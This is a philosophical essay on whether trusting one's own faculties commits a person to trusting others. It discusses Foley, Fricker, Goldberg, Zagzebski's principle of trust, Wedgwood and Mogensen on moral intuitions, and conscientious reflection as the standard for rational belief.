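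Fricker also holds this view of how people come to trust others. As people learn about the world, they gather evidence about their own reliability and other people's at the same time, and they often confirm another person's reliability directly. She thinks comparison with oneself is usually irrelevant, since people who know nothing about Australia's roads and weather still expect someone who has lived there to know about them.

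Critics could object that trust in others comes too early in life for experience to support it. Fricker answers that she is describing what justifies people's beliefs, not the order in which children acquire them. She also cites experiments reported by the psychologist Paul Harris, in which quite young children rejected an adult's word when it conflicted with what they had seen. But she concedes in a footnote that everyone goes through an early period of uncritical trust, so people can support their trust in others only locally, by checking particular people on particular subjects. They can't set aside everything they learned from others and then check all of it.

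This concession helps Foley more than the weak presumption does. If a person got most of her beliefs from others and can check others only against those beliefs, she can't coherently distrust everyone who supplied them. The argument from shared influence therefore establishes that general distrust of other people is inconsistent with self-trust, but not that a particular stranger deserves any trust, since that stranger may have supplied none of her beliefs.

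### Goldberg's reliabilist version

Foley and Fricker both start from what a person can work out about others from her own point of view, whereas Sanford Goldberg starts from how a belief was formed. His *Self-Trust and Extended Trust* (2013) applies process reliabilism, the theory that how good a belief is depends on the reliability of the process that formed it, to trust in one's own faculties and trust in another speaker. On this theory, a woman who trusts her eyes has justified beliefs about what she sees if her eyes are reliable, whether or not she can prove that they are. Goldberg thinks trust in a speaker should work the same way, so that how good the hearer's belief is depends mainly on how reliably the speaker produced the information. He thinks people resist this idea because of an individualistic outlook that reliabilists need not adopt.

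Goldberg had developed the idea in a 2010 book, *Relying on Others*. According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012), the book's central claim is that the process behind a hearer's belief includes the processes in the speaker's mind that led to the testimony. Suppose two patients are each told, correctly, that a medicine works. One heard it from a competent and honest speaker, and the other from someone who was trying to mislead him and told the truth by accident. Goldberg and his opponents agree that only the first patient knows that the medicine works. Goldberg adds that the second patient's belief is not even justified, because part of the process that produced it was a failed attempt to deceive him. His opponents think it is justified, and that the patient lacks knowledge only because he was lucky to end up with the truth.

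Goldberg supports his view by comparing testimony with memory. If a woman formed a belief carelessly ten years ago, remembering it perfectly today does not improve it. He thinks a hearer likewise inherits the faults of what the speaker passes on. Gerken points out that the careless belief was the woman's own doing, whereas the misled patient may have done nothing unreliable himself. Anna-Sara Malmgren, in a review of *Relying on Others*, adds that a belief can be justified or unjustified, and so can pass that status on through memory, but testimony does not seem capable of having that status. She also worries that the theory extends too far. If someone sees a man running from the beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming, the reliability of that belief depends on what is going on in the man's mind, though he has told the observer nothing.

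In Goldberg's most useful case, a sincere and generally reliable witness glances at a familiar-looking object that is slightly hidden, some way off and in poor light, and reports what it was. She is right, but her belief falls just short of the reliability that knowledge requires. Goldberg argues that her hearer lacks knowledge too, and that bad luck can't explain this, so the hearer must lack justification. Gerken replies that if a wholly unreliable speaker can deprive a hearer of knowledge without affecting the hearer's justification, then a nearly reliable one can do the same. Malmgren isn't sure that the hearer lacks knowledge.

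An older example from Frederick Schmitt counts more directly against Goldberg. After what looks like a thorough test, a doctor tells a patient that he certainly has strep throat, but she is only guessing. Most people will feel that the patient is as justified as one whose doctor did the test properly, since he had every reason to believe her. Goldberg's claim about justification therefore remains doubtful. But his opponents accept that a speaker's unreliability can deprive a hearer of knowledge, and this supports a version of the argument from shared influence. If a woman thinks she knows what her teachers told her, she is committed to thinking that they were neither guessing nor lying. That commitment concerns only people she has already believed, so it gives her no reason to start believing Anonymous.

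## The argument from treating like cases alike

Zagzebski wants her argument to cover strangers such as Anonymous, who have taught the reader nothing. Like Foley, she starts from self-trust, but she puts less weight on where a person's beliefs came from. Her main idea is that a person will find that any reason she has for trusting herself applies to other people too.

### Zagzebski's argument

Zagzebski (2009) argues in *Confianza epistémica y conflicto epistémico* ("Epistemic trust and epistemic conflict") that people who trust themselves must think that others are reliable, and that they must then rely on them. She argues for these claims separately because a person can think a source is reliable without relying on it.

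She has three arguments for thinking that others are reliable. The argument from like cases concerns a person's faculties as a whole:

1. A person has to think that her faculties are reliable as a whole, although she has no non-circular reason to think so.
2. She also has no non-circular reason to think that she is more reliable as a whole than other people.
3. If she has any reason for her general self-trust, it is something like being a self or being human, and other people are selves and human beings too.
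4. She should treat like cases alike.
5. So she must think that other people are generally reliable, even before she has evidence of it.

The argument from evidence concerns what a person finds out by using her faculties. Suppose she learns that she is good at remembering faces and bad at remembering dates, and learns in the same way that her sister is better with dates and her uncle is worse with both. If she accepts the evidence about herself, she has to accept the evidence about them.

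Zagzebski also argues from conscientiousness, by which she means caring about the truth and trying to get it, which involves being careful, open-minded and fair to people who disagree. A person trusts herself more when she is conscientious, and she has to trust her conscientiousness before she has evidence that it works, because she relies on it when she gathers evidence. When she looks at other people conscientiously, she finds that some of them are conscientious too. If conscientiousness is why she trusts herself, she has to trust them for the same reason. Zagzebski adds that the argument also holds if a person trusts a different quality in herself, because she will find that others have that quality as well.

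Zagzebski argues that someone who accepts all this but still prefers to rely on herself has to ignore her own evidence that others are reliable. Such a person could do that only if she valued her evidence because it was hers, and not because it led to the truth. Zagzebski calls this ethical egoism in the intellect, because the person favours herself for no reason that bears on what is true.

Whether the charge is fair depends on the situation. A woman with a good watch cares no less about the truth if she never asks the man beside her for the time. But suppose her watch shows four o'clock and he mentions that his shows ten past. If she thinks his watch is as good as hers and still gives it no weight, she does seem to favour her own just because it is hers. So Zagzebski's reply does not require anyone to seek out other people's opinions, but it does count against disregarding an opinion one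 already knows about and believes to be reliable. Fricker grants this step for the sake of argument and instead criticises the claim that others are reliable.

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski defines being rational as doing a better job of what people do naturally. Matthew Benton objects in *Believing on Authority* (2014) that someone who trusts himself more than others might well be rational in this sense. Zagzebski can still call him unreasonable if he cares about the truth, but then her argument depends on his care for the truth rather than on her definition of rationality.

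### The principle of trust

Zagzebski combines these arguments in what she calls the principle of trust. Any reason a person has to trust herself applies to many other people, and her reason for trusting herself in general applies to everyone. A person has no reason to think she is specially placed to know the truth, and she should not treat herself as if she were.

Zagzebski herself doubts that anyone should accept the principle without limit. If people trusted it more than anything else, in a world of perfect reasoning and communication they would all end up with the same beliefs, emotions and moral principles, and would differ only in their first-hand experiences. In the actual world, where many disagreements never end, they would have to keep giving up whatever others reject, and she thinks they would lose part of themselves each time. She also doubts that most of the people she trusts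 accept the principle in full.

These are reasons to dislike the conclusion, but they don't show which of her premises is false. They also count mainly against trusting others as much as oneself. The 2012 version, in which another person's belief always gives one some reason to share it, is much weaker and has no such consequences. In this version, as Anderson quotes it, a conscientious person comes to believe that other normal adults have the same natural desire for truth and the same general abilities as she has. She trusts herself in general, and she accepts that she should treat like cases alike, which Zagzebski takes to be known a priori. So she is committed to trusting them in general too. If she also finds that another person holds a belief conscientiously, she has a stronger reason to share it.

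Zagzebski thinks the arguments from evidence and conscientiousness are stronger than the argument from like cases because they don't need the principle that like cases should be treated alike. A woman who refuses to believe that her sister is good with dates, despite having evidence that she is, distrusts her own evidence. A woman who refuses to trust a stranger has only failed to extend her trust in herself to someone else. She can defend herself by denying that the two cases are alike, or that she has to treat them alike. Zagzebski notes that the same weakness affects trust in other people's emotions. A woman's contempt for a swindler doesn't by itself require her to trust her neighbour's contempt for somebody else, so she needs the principle to reach that conclusion.

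However, the stronger arguments cover fewer people. Anderson presents a dilemma about conscientiousness. If it is easy, and nearly everyone is conscientious most of the time, it is too common to solve the problems Zagzebski uses it to solve. But if it means using one's faculties as well as one can, most people usually aren't conscientious, and we will seldom have evidence that a particular person is. The argument from evidence has a similar limit, since it supports trust only in people about whom one has some evidence, and an epistemic egoist already accepts trusting them. Neither argument gives the reader a reason to believe Anonymous, about whom she knows nothing, so Zagzebski's universalism depends on the argument from like cases, which Zagzebski considers weaker.

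### Trust that starts from admiration

Zagzebski describes another way people come to trust others, which also doesn't depend on the principle about like cases. It starts from people's trust in their own emotions. She cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a family who cook and eat their dog after a car kills it. Most said this was wrong and stayed sure of it even when their reasons failed under questioning, which Zagzebski takes to show that they trusted their disgust. She doesn't claim they were right to trust it, and she accepts that emotional reactions are often excessive. But she thinks people check emotions much as they check perception and memory, by looking again and comparing their responses with other people's, and that some emotions pass these checks.

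One of these emotions is admiration. Zagzebski holds that to admire someone is to find them attractive in a way that makes one want to imitate them. If a woman admires how a colleague weighs evidence, she wants to think as he does, which can include believing what he believes. If she trusts her admiration, she is already committed to trusting him. Zagzebski considers this the most basic kind of trust, since she thinks people trust their own conscientiousness only because they admire it.

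People learn whom to believe partly by admiring them, and a student may do so long before she can assess a teacher's results. But admiration is selective, so it gives her no reason to trust a stranger. If she can point to the colleague's care with evidence, that care is a reason to trust him, and an egoist would accept it. If she can't say what she admires, she may be responding to his confidence or good manners. Zagzebski can correctly answer that people have no non-circular support for their other faculties either. But people can avoid believing those they admire, so they can't defend this trust by saying they have no alternative.

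### Fricker's second bridge

Fricker thinks that Zagzebski's 2012 argument relies on BP5, the bridging principle that anyone who trusts her own faculties should trust relevantly similar faculties in others. BP5 requires only that a person rely on her faculties, so it would apply even to someone who has suspended judgement about them.

It is not obvious how relying on oneself but not on someone else could be inconsistent. Actions usually conflict because of the beliefs behind them, as when a man stays indoors to keep cool and then turns on the heating. Fricker illustrates a different kind of conflict with a teacher who finds that several children have stolen from a stationery cupboard. She isn't sure whether they deserve to lose their sweets at break or only a telling-off. But if she takes away one child's sweets, she must in fairness take away the others', even if punishing the first child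 was a mistake. In the same way, a woman might have no view on whether she is reliable but still believe that she and her neighbour are equally reliable. According to BP5, if she trusts herself, she must trust him.

Fricker gives two reasons to doubt how much BP5 would achieve. First, it doesn't specify who is relevantly similar, so an egotist could accept it and still insist, absurdly but not incoherently, that everyone else is her inferior. Second, as she did against Foley, Fricker denies that being human makes people equally reliable about interesting matters.

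Her main objection is to the principle itself, and it extends her comparison of self-trust with crossing a rickety bridge to escape a predator. Suppose the fugitive survives and later comes to another bridge that looks just as rickety, with nothing chasing her. She can consistently refuse to cross it, because this time she has a choice. People likewise have a choice about relying on another person's faculties, so what permits self-trust does not require them to trust anyone else, even someone they regard as their equal.

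Anne Baril makes a similar objection in her review of *Epistemic Authority*. On Baril's reading, Zagzebski defends self-trust on the ground that it resolves dissonance, the conflict people feel when they find they cannot prove their faculties reliable. Baril imagines a person who trusts herself because somebody will give her a cupcake if she does. Another person, Joe, has similar faculties, but this gives her no reason to trust him unless she will get a cupcake for that too. Baril thinks the same holds if the reward is peace of mind, or if the person can't help trusting herself.

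Zagzebski could answer that there is a second cupcake. A woman who trusts herself, believes that Joe is just like her and distrusts him may also feel a conflict. But some people will not feel it, and those who do could get rid of it by trusting themselves a little less.

A better reply is that most people not only rely on their faculties but also believe them to be reliable, and Zagzebski includes this belief in self-trust. The fugitive has no such belief about the bridge. If she thought it was safe because it had steel cables, she would have to think the same of any bridge with similar cables. This reply again gives people a reason to trust others, but it depends on BP2, the principle about features that explain a person's reliability. Fricker accepts BP2, so the dispute is again about which features explain reliability on which subjects.

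The bridge comparison also has a limit that favours Zagzebski. People cannot avoid relying on their faculties as a whole, but they can avoid relying on any particular opinion. Suppose a woman has learned, by using her own eyes and memory, that her neighbour judges distances as well as she does. She thinks a wardrobe will go through a gap in a wall, and he thinks it won't. She can't justify going by her own estimate by saying that she has no choice. Given what she believes about him, she should count his estimate as well. This is an instance of the argument from evidence, which Fricker's objection to BP5 does not affect.

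### Respect as a reason for belief

If BP5 is wrong, its appeal needs an explanation. Fricker asks when it matters that we treat like cases alike. Someone who accepts a chocolate one day and declines one the next, in the same circumstances, is capricious, but nobody has grounds for complaint. The children in the classroom would have grounds, because the teacher owes them fair treatment. So Fricker suggests that universalism attracts people because they think that they owe others as much respect as they give themselves, and that this respect includes believing others until there is a reason not to. She compares this to the presumption of innocence in British law.

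Fricker rejects the thought because she holds that reasons for belief must bear on truth. It might be polite, loyal or respectful to believe that a minister lied, but that does not bear on whether the minister lied. At most, it is a reason to try to bring oneself to believe it. She adds that people can show respect in other ways, such as by listening carefully, being willing to think again, or looking into a person's credentials. If respect did justify belief, it would do so directly. Everyone would owe others respect however much they trusted themselves, so the argument from self-trust would be unnecessary.

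Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, gives some support to this diagnosis. Replying to Anderson's worry that universalism changes few beliefs, she takes no position on how many it changes, but insists that there is still "a world of difference" between approaching other people as innocent until proven guilty and telling them to prove their innocence. She thinks the universalist's attitude makes people humbler and counteracts their tendency to inflate themselves.

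The legal comparison does not help her much. A juror can think the defendant probably did it and still vote to acquit, because the presumption of innocence governs how the court treats him, not what jurors believe. Her point about humility is better, because it can bear on truth. If people do overrate their own judgement, a habit of giving weight to other people's judgement would make their beliefs more accurate. But that depends on evidence about how people misjudge themselves, and an egoist could adopt the habit on the same evidence.

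### Wedgwood's asymmetry

Ralph Wedgwood denies that the cases are alike. He is writing about moral intuitions, the judgements that strike a person as true without any reasoning. As Feldman and Warfield (2010) summarise his view in *Disagreement*, it is rational for a person to have a special "fundamental trust" in her own moral intuitions, and impossible for her to have the same sort of trust in other people's. Two people who are equally well placed to judge may therefore each rationally have more confidence in their own view.

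Only a person's own intuitions can guide her directly. Suppose it strikes a woman that it would be cruel to read out a colleague's private letter. She can go straight from this intuition to believing that it would be cruel. If it strikes her friend as harmless, his intuition can influence her only through her belief that he has it.

Wedgwood seems to be right about this, but it may show only that people have easier access to their own intuitions. Suppose a woman has a thermometer on her wall, and her neighbour reads his to her over the telephone. She can look at her own, but to use his she has to hear him correctly and trust him to read it properly. These extra steps may justify slightly less confidence in his reading. But once she is sure what his thermometer showed, it counts for as much as hers, provided that the two are equally good. Zagzebski takes this view of faculties in general.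 She grants that people's own faculties come first, because they use them to find out about everyone else, but she denies that this makes their own faculties more reliable.

Defenders of Wedgwood can object that an intuition is not like an instrument. A woman needs some reason to think that the thermometer on her wall works, but her intuitions can guide her without her having any beliefs about them. For Wedgwood, this is part of what rationality is. According to the abstract of *The moral evil demons* (Wedgwood 2010), rationality depends on a thinker's internal mental states, and this creates an asymmetry between her own intuitions and other people's beliefs. But her belief that her friend has a contrary intuition is also one of her internal mental states, and the fact that it is internal doesn't settle how much weight she should give it.

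The asymmetry also raises a difficulty about a person's past intuitions. Suppose a woman reads in her diary from ten years ago that eating meat struck her as wrong. She no longer has that intuition and doesn't remember having it, so it can affect her only through her belief that she once had it, just as a friend's intuition can affect her only through a belief about the friend. If direct guidance made an intuition worth more, she should treat her own old one as she would treat anyone else's. The asymmetry would then favour her present self over everyone, including her past self, which is less natural than favouring herself over other people. So Wedgwood explains why a person may start from her own intuitions without evidence about them, but not why they should still count for more once she knows other people's.

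### Gibbard and moral judgement

Moral questions are a hard test for Fricker's view that people should trust others on the basis of evidence. A woman can check her brother's memory of a door against a photograph, but she has no similar way to check his sense of right and wrong. Her evidence that he is a good judge will mostly be that he agrees with her. The argument from self-trust therefore matters more here, because there may be no other way to support trust in people whose moral views differ from one's own.

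Allan Gibbard gave an argument of this kind in 1990 for normative judgements, meaning judgements about what people ought to do, think or feel. Mogensen (2016) explains in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* that Gibbard and Foley reason in much the same way, so Gibbard's argument also rests on facts about influence and similarity and applies only to the extent that those facts hold. It has less force when the other person comes from a different moral tradition. Disagreement itself also weakens it, because a sharp conflict of intuitions is evidence that the other person's mind works differently.

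Mogensen describes two people who agree on every moral question except whether incest between consenting adults is wrong. One finds it wrong, the other finds it permissible, and neither has any further argument. Their disagreement is evidence that being right about every other moral question does not help anyone judge this one. A person's record on the other questions may predict whether they are right about this one no better than a coin toss, so it may not give either of them a reason to trust the other here.

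Mogensen therefore drops the facts about influence and similarity and argues a priori, for moral intuitions only. People may rely on their own moral intuitions without evidence that they are reliable, and no basic difference between oneself and others could justify denying other people's intuitions the same trust. So if a person knows that somebody else has a moral intuition, she has as much initial reason to accept it as if it were her own. This principle applies only to intuitions she knows about, so it already allows for the difference in access. To show that being the same person is irrelevant, Mogensen adapts Derek Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters in survival. Parfit imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, but he has no more to fear than if only one of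 them had woken up. One could similarly doubt that either has less reason to trust the man's earlier intuitions merely because neither is strictly the same person as him.

This is a good argument against the idea that an intuition counts for more just because it is mine. Whether it also supports trusting others as much as myself depends on what justifies self-trust. Mogensen admits that some plausible accounts of self-trust would not support the conclusion, and Fricker's looks like one of them. If having an intuition gives a person positive support for a belief, it is hard to see why the same intuition in someone else should give none. But if the person is merely not at fault for relying on what she cannot avoid, she has no such support to extend to others.

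Zagzebski's premise that nobody has a non-circular reason to think herself more reliable than others survives all these objections. But it establishes only that a person has no initial reason to think herself a better judge than a stranger, which would be equally true if both were bad judges. The principle of treating like cases alike still holds for a person who believes that she is reliable and has some idea why, and it commits her to trusting people who share whatever explains her reliability. It places no such demand on people who merely rely on themselves. The argument from evidence survives in full, as does the charge of intellectual egoism against anyone who knows what a reliable person thinks and gives it no weight.

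## Conscientious reflection as the standard for rational self-trust

Self-trust is prima facie, so a person needs a way to tell when to withdraw it, whether from a single memory or a long-held opinion. Since nobody can check their faculties without using them, Foley and Zagzebski judge self-trust from the person's own perspective, asking whether she would still hold her beliefs after examining them as carefully as she could.

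According to PhilPeople's summary of his 1993 book *Working Without a Net*, Foley held that people have rational opinions when they meet their own internal standards. In a 2001 passage quoted in First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws*, he describes rationality as making oneself invulnerable, as far as possible, to one's own intellectual criticism. A person's opinions, and the faculties and methods behind them, must be able to withstand her "own, most severe critical scrutiny", though she does not have to carry out that scrutiny. A man who believes a rumour is irrational if he would be embarrassed to remember where he heard it, even if he never stops to remember.

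### What it takes to survive reflection

Zagzebski thinks people naturally want their beliefs and emotions to fit one another and the world. She takes a clash between them, which she calls dissonance, as a sign that something in their minds does not fit the world. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she gives the example of seeming to remember turning off the sprinklers and then hearing them come on. She gives up that memory at once, but other clashes take thought. Her test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection, in which a person aims at the truth and carefully considers everything else in her mind, including her perceptions, memories, emotions and trust in other people.

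A belief must survive continued reflection. Zagzebski reasons that later evidence will not disconfirm a true belief, so to believe something is to expect that one's future reasons will not count against it. Someone whose later reasons do count against a belief should change her mind, which brings her closer to the truth. Because reflection covers everything in her mind, she can sometimes keep the belief and give up something that conflicts with it instead. For example, a woman might keep her good opinion of a friend and stop trusting the person who accused him.

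Zagzebski also thinks that people partly decide what their future selves will be like. Each person has to choose which beliefs to keep as part of who she is, and Zagzebski thinks people can be especially confident that their moral and religious beliefs will survive. This is the weakest part of her account. If a woman has decided never to give up a belief, still holding it in ten years is no sign that it is true.

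### Deliberative and theoretical reasons

In *First Person and Third Person Reasons and Religious Epistemology*, Zagzebski (2011) distinguishes two kinds of reasons that a person can reflect on. Theoretical reasons are facts that bear logically or statistically on whether a claim is true. Anyone can consider them, and they would support the claim even if nobody had noticed them. Deliberative reasons are states of a person's own mind, such as experiences and intuitions, that indicate to her that something is true and that only she can have.

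Zagzebski's example is the claim that driving while talking on a mobile phone is dangerous. Studies showing that drivers on the phone react more slowly and have more accidents are theoretical reasons to believe it. If a woman once nearly hit a cyclist while on the phone, that experience is a deliberative reason for her. If she tells her brother about it, the fact that it happened is a theoretical reason for both of them, but only she had the experience.

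Zagzebski treats trust differently, because people can't share it in this way. A woman who trusts the researchers has a deliberative reason to believe their conclusion, but her trust isn't part of the evidence that using a phone while driving is dangerous. It would be just as dangerous if everyone thought it safe. Her trust in herself is more basic, because she can't rely on the studies unless she trusts herself to have understood them and left nothing out.

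Zagzebski holds that the two kinds of reasons can't be added together. A person can combine theoretical reasons in a calculation like the one about Anonymous and the frozen lake. Her trust in a friend can't go into that calculation, although it can make her more confident of the conclusion. Only the person herself can settle, by reflecting, how much each kind of reason should count.

Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues (2018), in *Conscientiousness and Other Problems*, ask what a person should do when her theoretical and deliberative reasons conflict. If her deliberative reasons settle what she should believe, they see little role left for the evidence. Zagzebski had already written that people get access to theoretical reasons by trusting themselves when they are conscientious. That explains why a person needs self-trust to use the studies, but not how much the studies should count against an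 intuition that she trusts.

The distinction between theoretical and deliberative reasons also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Zagzebski allows that a friend's record of being right is a theoretical reason to believe him, and that trust in him is a deliberative reason. If a woman trusts him because of his record and lets both reasons raise her confidence, she gives his opinion too much weight. Her trust should then add nothing to the weight of the record. The distinction is more useful where a person has no record to go on, as with basic trust in oneself.

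### How reflection leads to authority

Zagzebski's route from self-trust to authority runs through the standard of surviving reflection:

1. A person trusts her own faculties, especially when she uses them conscientiously.
2. By using them conscientiously, she finds that someone else is better placed than she is on some subject.
3. She judges that if she believes what this person believes, her beliefs will survive her reflection better than if she works things out alone.
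4. So, by her own standard, she should take this person as an authority on that subject.

A person can also reach the conclusion by judging that she is more likely to get the truth by believing the authority, and Zagzebski thinks that even an egoist should accept this version. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons, rather than being added to her other evidence. She borrows this idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls such replacing reasons pre-emptive. For example, if a driver stops at a red light on the authority of the law, the legal requirement replaces his own reasons for and against stopping.

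Always deferring to a more reliable judge might be wise. Suppose a patient answers yes-or-no medical questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, her doctor does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always believes the doctor, but only 80 per cent of the time if she sides with herself in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements.

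In the 2014 symposium on Zagzebski's book in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, Arnon Keren objected that a person can also suspend judgement. In the example, the doctor is right about 95 per cent of the time when the patient agrees with him and about 79 per cent when she doesn't. If she wants to be at least 85 per cent sure before she believes anything, she should suspend judgement when they disagree, so her own opinion still matters. Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that the patient will do best to follow the authority in that as well. But the doctor can't take the patient's opinion into account if he hasn't heard it.

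Pre-emption works better when the doctor is much more reliable than the patient. If he were right 99 per cent of the time and she were right 55 per cent of the time, he would still be right in nearly 99 per cent of their disagreements, and she would lose almost no accuracy by ignoring her own opinion. Pre-emption also works when she has to act, for example by deciding whether to take a medicine, because she can't then suspend judgement.

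### A brain in a vat, a careless man and a closed sect

Suppose scientists keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it experiences of an ordinary life. It reflects carefully, and its experiences never conflict. Foley accepts that such a brain can be rational even though its opinions are massively unreliable, and Zagzebski's account commits her to much the same view. Pritchard and Ryan (2014), in *Zagzebski on Rationality*, contend that her account is particularly vulnerable to radical scepticism. She replies that she argues only that trusting oneself is more rational than being a sceptic, and that she never meant to refute scepticism.

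The vat case also shows that a belief's actual survival cannot be what makes it rational. Suppose the scientists wake one brain on Friday and leave its twin asleep. Until then the two had the same experiences and reflected equally well, but only the sleeping twin's beliefs survive. If survival made beliefs rational, the brain that stays deceived would have been more rational on Thursday than the one about to learn the truth.

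A similar problem arises when a careless man happens to be right. He reads in a horoscope that he should avoid bridges and concludes, correctly, that the bridge into town is closed. His belief will survive conscientious reflection, because he will see the barriers when he gets there, but he was not rational to hold it. Zagzebski could require him to judge, when he forms the belief, that it will survive this reflection. He made no such judgement, so he fails this test, but so does anyone who studies the evidence carefully without considering whether the belief will survive.

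The verdicts on these cases are better if the way a person forms a belief has to survive reflection. In her 2014 reply, Zagzebski says that people must form their beliefs in a way that will survive reflection but need not ask themselves whether it will. The brain in the vat meets this standard on Thursday, since it used its faculties well. The careless man fails if reflection would show him that horoscopes are no guide to bridges. Foley's standard gives the same verdict on him unless his deepest standards approve of horoscopes, in which case Foley has to call him rational. Zagzebski can point to all the later occasions on which horoscopes will mislead him, though this helps only if he notices them.

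The hardest case is a woman who grew up in an isolated sect. She reads everything in its library, asks the elders difficult questions, and is satisfied with their answers. She is rational by Foley's standard if her own deepest standards approve of what she finds. Zagzebski holds that a community has authority for a member who conscientiously judges that what "We" believe will survive her reflection better than what she would work out on her own, and this woman may well judge that.

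Zagzebski can demand more of the woman than Foley's standard does. The woman's self-trust commits her to some trust in outsiders, and Zagzebski wrote in 2017 that outsiders' view of a community is prima facie trustworthy, so members need a reason to reject it. The woman fails this standard if she dismisses outsiders simply because they are outsiders. But the elders may have given her an apparent reason by teaching her that outsiders have never read the scriptures. She is then rational and probably wrong, rather like the brain, except that she could find out more by leaving.

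### Whether the standard gives any guidance

At the same symposium, Orozco and King (2014), in *Conscientious Self-Reflection to the Rescue?*, objected that Zagzebski's standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. They read her as requiring a person to judge what her future self will conclude after conscientious reflection. They imagine a physicist who carefully designs her experiments, repeats them many times, and comes to believe that the Higgs boson exists. Her belief is rational even though she never asks what her future self will think. If rational belief required this judgment, hardly anyone would have many rational beliefs.

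Orozco and King change the case to show that conscientious reflection is not sufficient. The physicist now tries conscientiously to predict what she will believe later, but a cognitive malfunction makes her badly misread her evidence about this. She concludes that she will later believe in the particle, and for that reason alone she believes in it now. Orozco and King think that neither her prediction nor her belief in the particle is rational.

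They also doubt that thinking about one's future self helps. If the physicist expects to be less reliable later, perhaps because of an illness, she has no reason to defer to her later opinion, and if she expects to be equally reliable, she has no reason to prefer it to her present one. Deferring makes sense only if she has reason to think she will be more reliable and knows what she will conclude. But if she does become more reliable, it will usually be because she has gained evidence or insight that she now lacks, so she can seldom predict the conclusion. They add that she should get on with her work instead of wondering about it.

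Zagzebski replied that her critics had misunderstood her. On her view, nobody has to believe what her future self will believe, and the physicist does not need to think about that self at all. If the physicist has reason to expect different data, she should hold her belief provisionally. Otherwise she bets that future evidence will not disconfirm it. This answers the objection about necessity, since the physicist's methods would survive reflection. It also helps with the malfunction, because a method that malfunctions in that way would not survive a careful check.

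However, Orozco and King had grounds for their reading. They quote a passage from the 2012 book in which Zagzebski says that what matters in a disagreement is what a person predicts will satisfy her future reflection. Her argument for authority also depends on a judgement about what will survive reflection. A better defence than the one she gave is that a patient can't predict which diagnosis she will accept next year, but she can predict that whatever her doctor concludes will satisfy her more than her own guess, and that comparison is all she needs to choose between them.

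The standard helps the physicist less. As Zagzebski now explains it, it amounts to weighing her data as carefully as she can, which is good advice that she was already following. The standard may still correctly describe what makes her rational, but it does not help her decide whether the particle exists.

### Whether inner harmony is the right aim

In *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), Elizabeth Fricker objects to Zagzebski's view that people regulate themselves rationally by resolving mental conflict, or dissonance, and so restoring harmony. Fricker argues that epistemic rationality is different from the psychological mechanisms that remove dissonance, and that the two sometimes lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a man who is proud of his driving and causes an accident can restore his peace of mind more quickly by blaming the other driver than by admitting that he drives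 badly.

*A Review of Linda Zagzebski's Epistemic Authority* (Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case. A father has overwhelming evidence that his son has died in a war, but he is psychologically unable to believe it. He knows that his belief that his son is alive will not change, so he can reach harmony only by giving up whatever conflicts with it, including his trust in everyone who tells him the truth. The belief will survive all his reflection, yet he is not justified in holding it.

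Zagzebski answered that the father is not conscientious. He would have to keep inventing reasons why sources he has always trusted are now mistaken, and someone who does that is trying to keep a belief whatever happens instead of trying to find the truth. If he really can't do otherwise, he can't be rational about his son, and she sees nothing more to say. Her critics agree that he is irrational and that nobody should blame him, so they disagree with her only about whether her theory supports this verdict.

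In their 2018 rejoinder, Alex and colleagues argue that it does not. If being conscientious means doing one's best as one sees it, the father may be conscientious. If it means using one's faculties in an objectively good way, he is not conscientious, but Zagzebski then has to explain what makes one way better than another. She can also no longer say that people should go with whatever they trust most.

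Fricker's objection leads to the same difficulty. Zagzebski can reply that harmony was never the only aim, since people also want their beliefs to fit the world. She also conceded in 2014 that a person need not remove all dissonance, and thanked Benton for the suggestion that someone might go on trusting herself while still wanting a proof she knows she can't have. On this account, dissonance is a warning that something may be wrong, and a person who gets rid of it without looking for the cause has not reflected conscientiously. This view is better than the one Fricker attacks, but it relies on the desire for truth where harmony was meant to be enough. Two people who both want the truth may resolve the same clash in opposite ways, and we can't tell from harmony which of them did it better.

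### Reflection and the authorities that shape it

A person uses reflection to choose her authorities, and those authorities then influence how she reflects. Cottingham (2014), in *Authority and Trust*, thinks this threatens Zagzebski's defence of moral and religious authority. A devout Catholic from Dublin may judge conscientiously that his Church's teaching will survive his reflection. If he had grown up in Baghdad, he might have judged the same of Islam just as sincerely. His later reflection can't settle which judgement is better, because whichever tradition he accepts will have shaped that reflection. Cottingham thinks the problem is less serious for basic logic and arithmetic, since people can't coherently distrust them.

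Zagzebski agreed that this is a serious danger, but replied that reflective people can recognise wisdom in very different periods, as they do in Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha, and that traditions preserve their insights through changes in fashion. People may still be wrong, but she saw no better alternative than to trust the wisest among us and our ability to identify them. This helps against the worry that a single age may be mistaken. But the Catholic and the Muslim can both give this reply, and each learned from his own tradition whom to count as wise.

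The philosopher I. Gasparov argues that someone needs to know a subject well to recognise an authority on it, so the people who most need an authority are the least able to find one. Maslov (2022) replies in *Epistemic Autonomy, Authority and Trust* that a person needs only the general ability to judge and some norms of good inquiry, which she learns from her society. She can then assess whether a supposed authority is careful and honest without knowing the subject, and she can withdraw her trust if she later finds that the authority breaks those norms.

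Maslov's reply works for a patient choosing a doctor. She did not learn from the doctor what honesty is, or how to tell whether she still has a fever, so she can notice if he lies or if his treatments keep failing. The woman in the sect learned her norms from the elders, and if they taught her that doubt is pride, she will blame herself for doubts that should have led her to withdraw her trust. Cottingham suggests that people test a religious tradition by entering it and seeing whether it enriches their lives, but the woman in the sect has lived in one since birth, and it taught her what to count as enrichment.

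This circularity does most harm when people can check an authority only by means it has supplied. Zagzebski's best answer is her requirement that communities take outsiders' views of them seriously. Alex and colleagues object that a community can recognise outsiders as rational and still resolve each disagreement in favour of its own beliefs, because its members trust those most. They think the community will keep its prejudices this way even if everyone is sincere. To meet this objection, Zagzebski would have to say that an outsider's criticism sometimes obliges people to give up a belief they trust more than they trust the critic, which her standard does not allow.

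## Whether evidence of bias and error defeats self-trust

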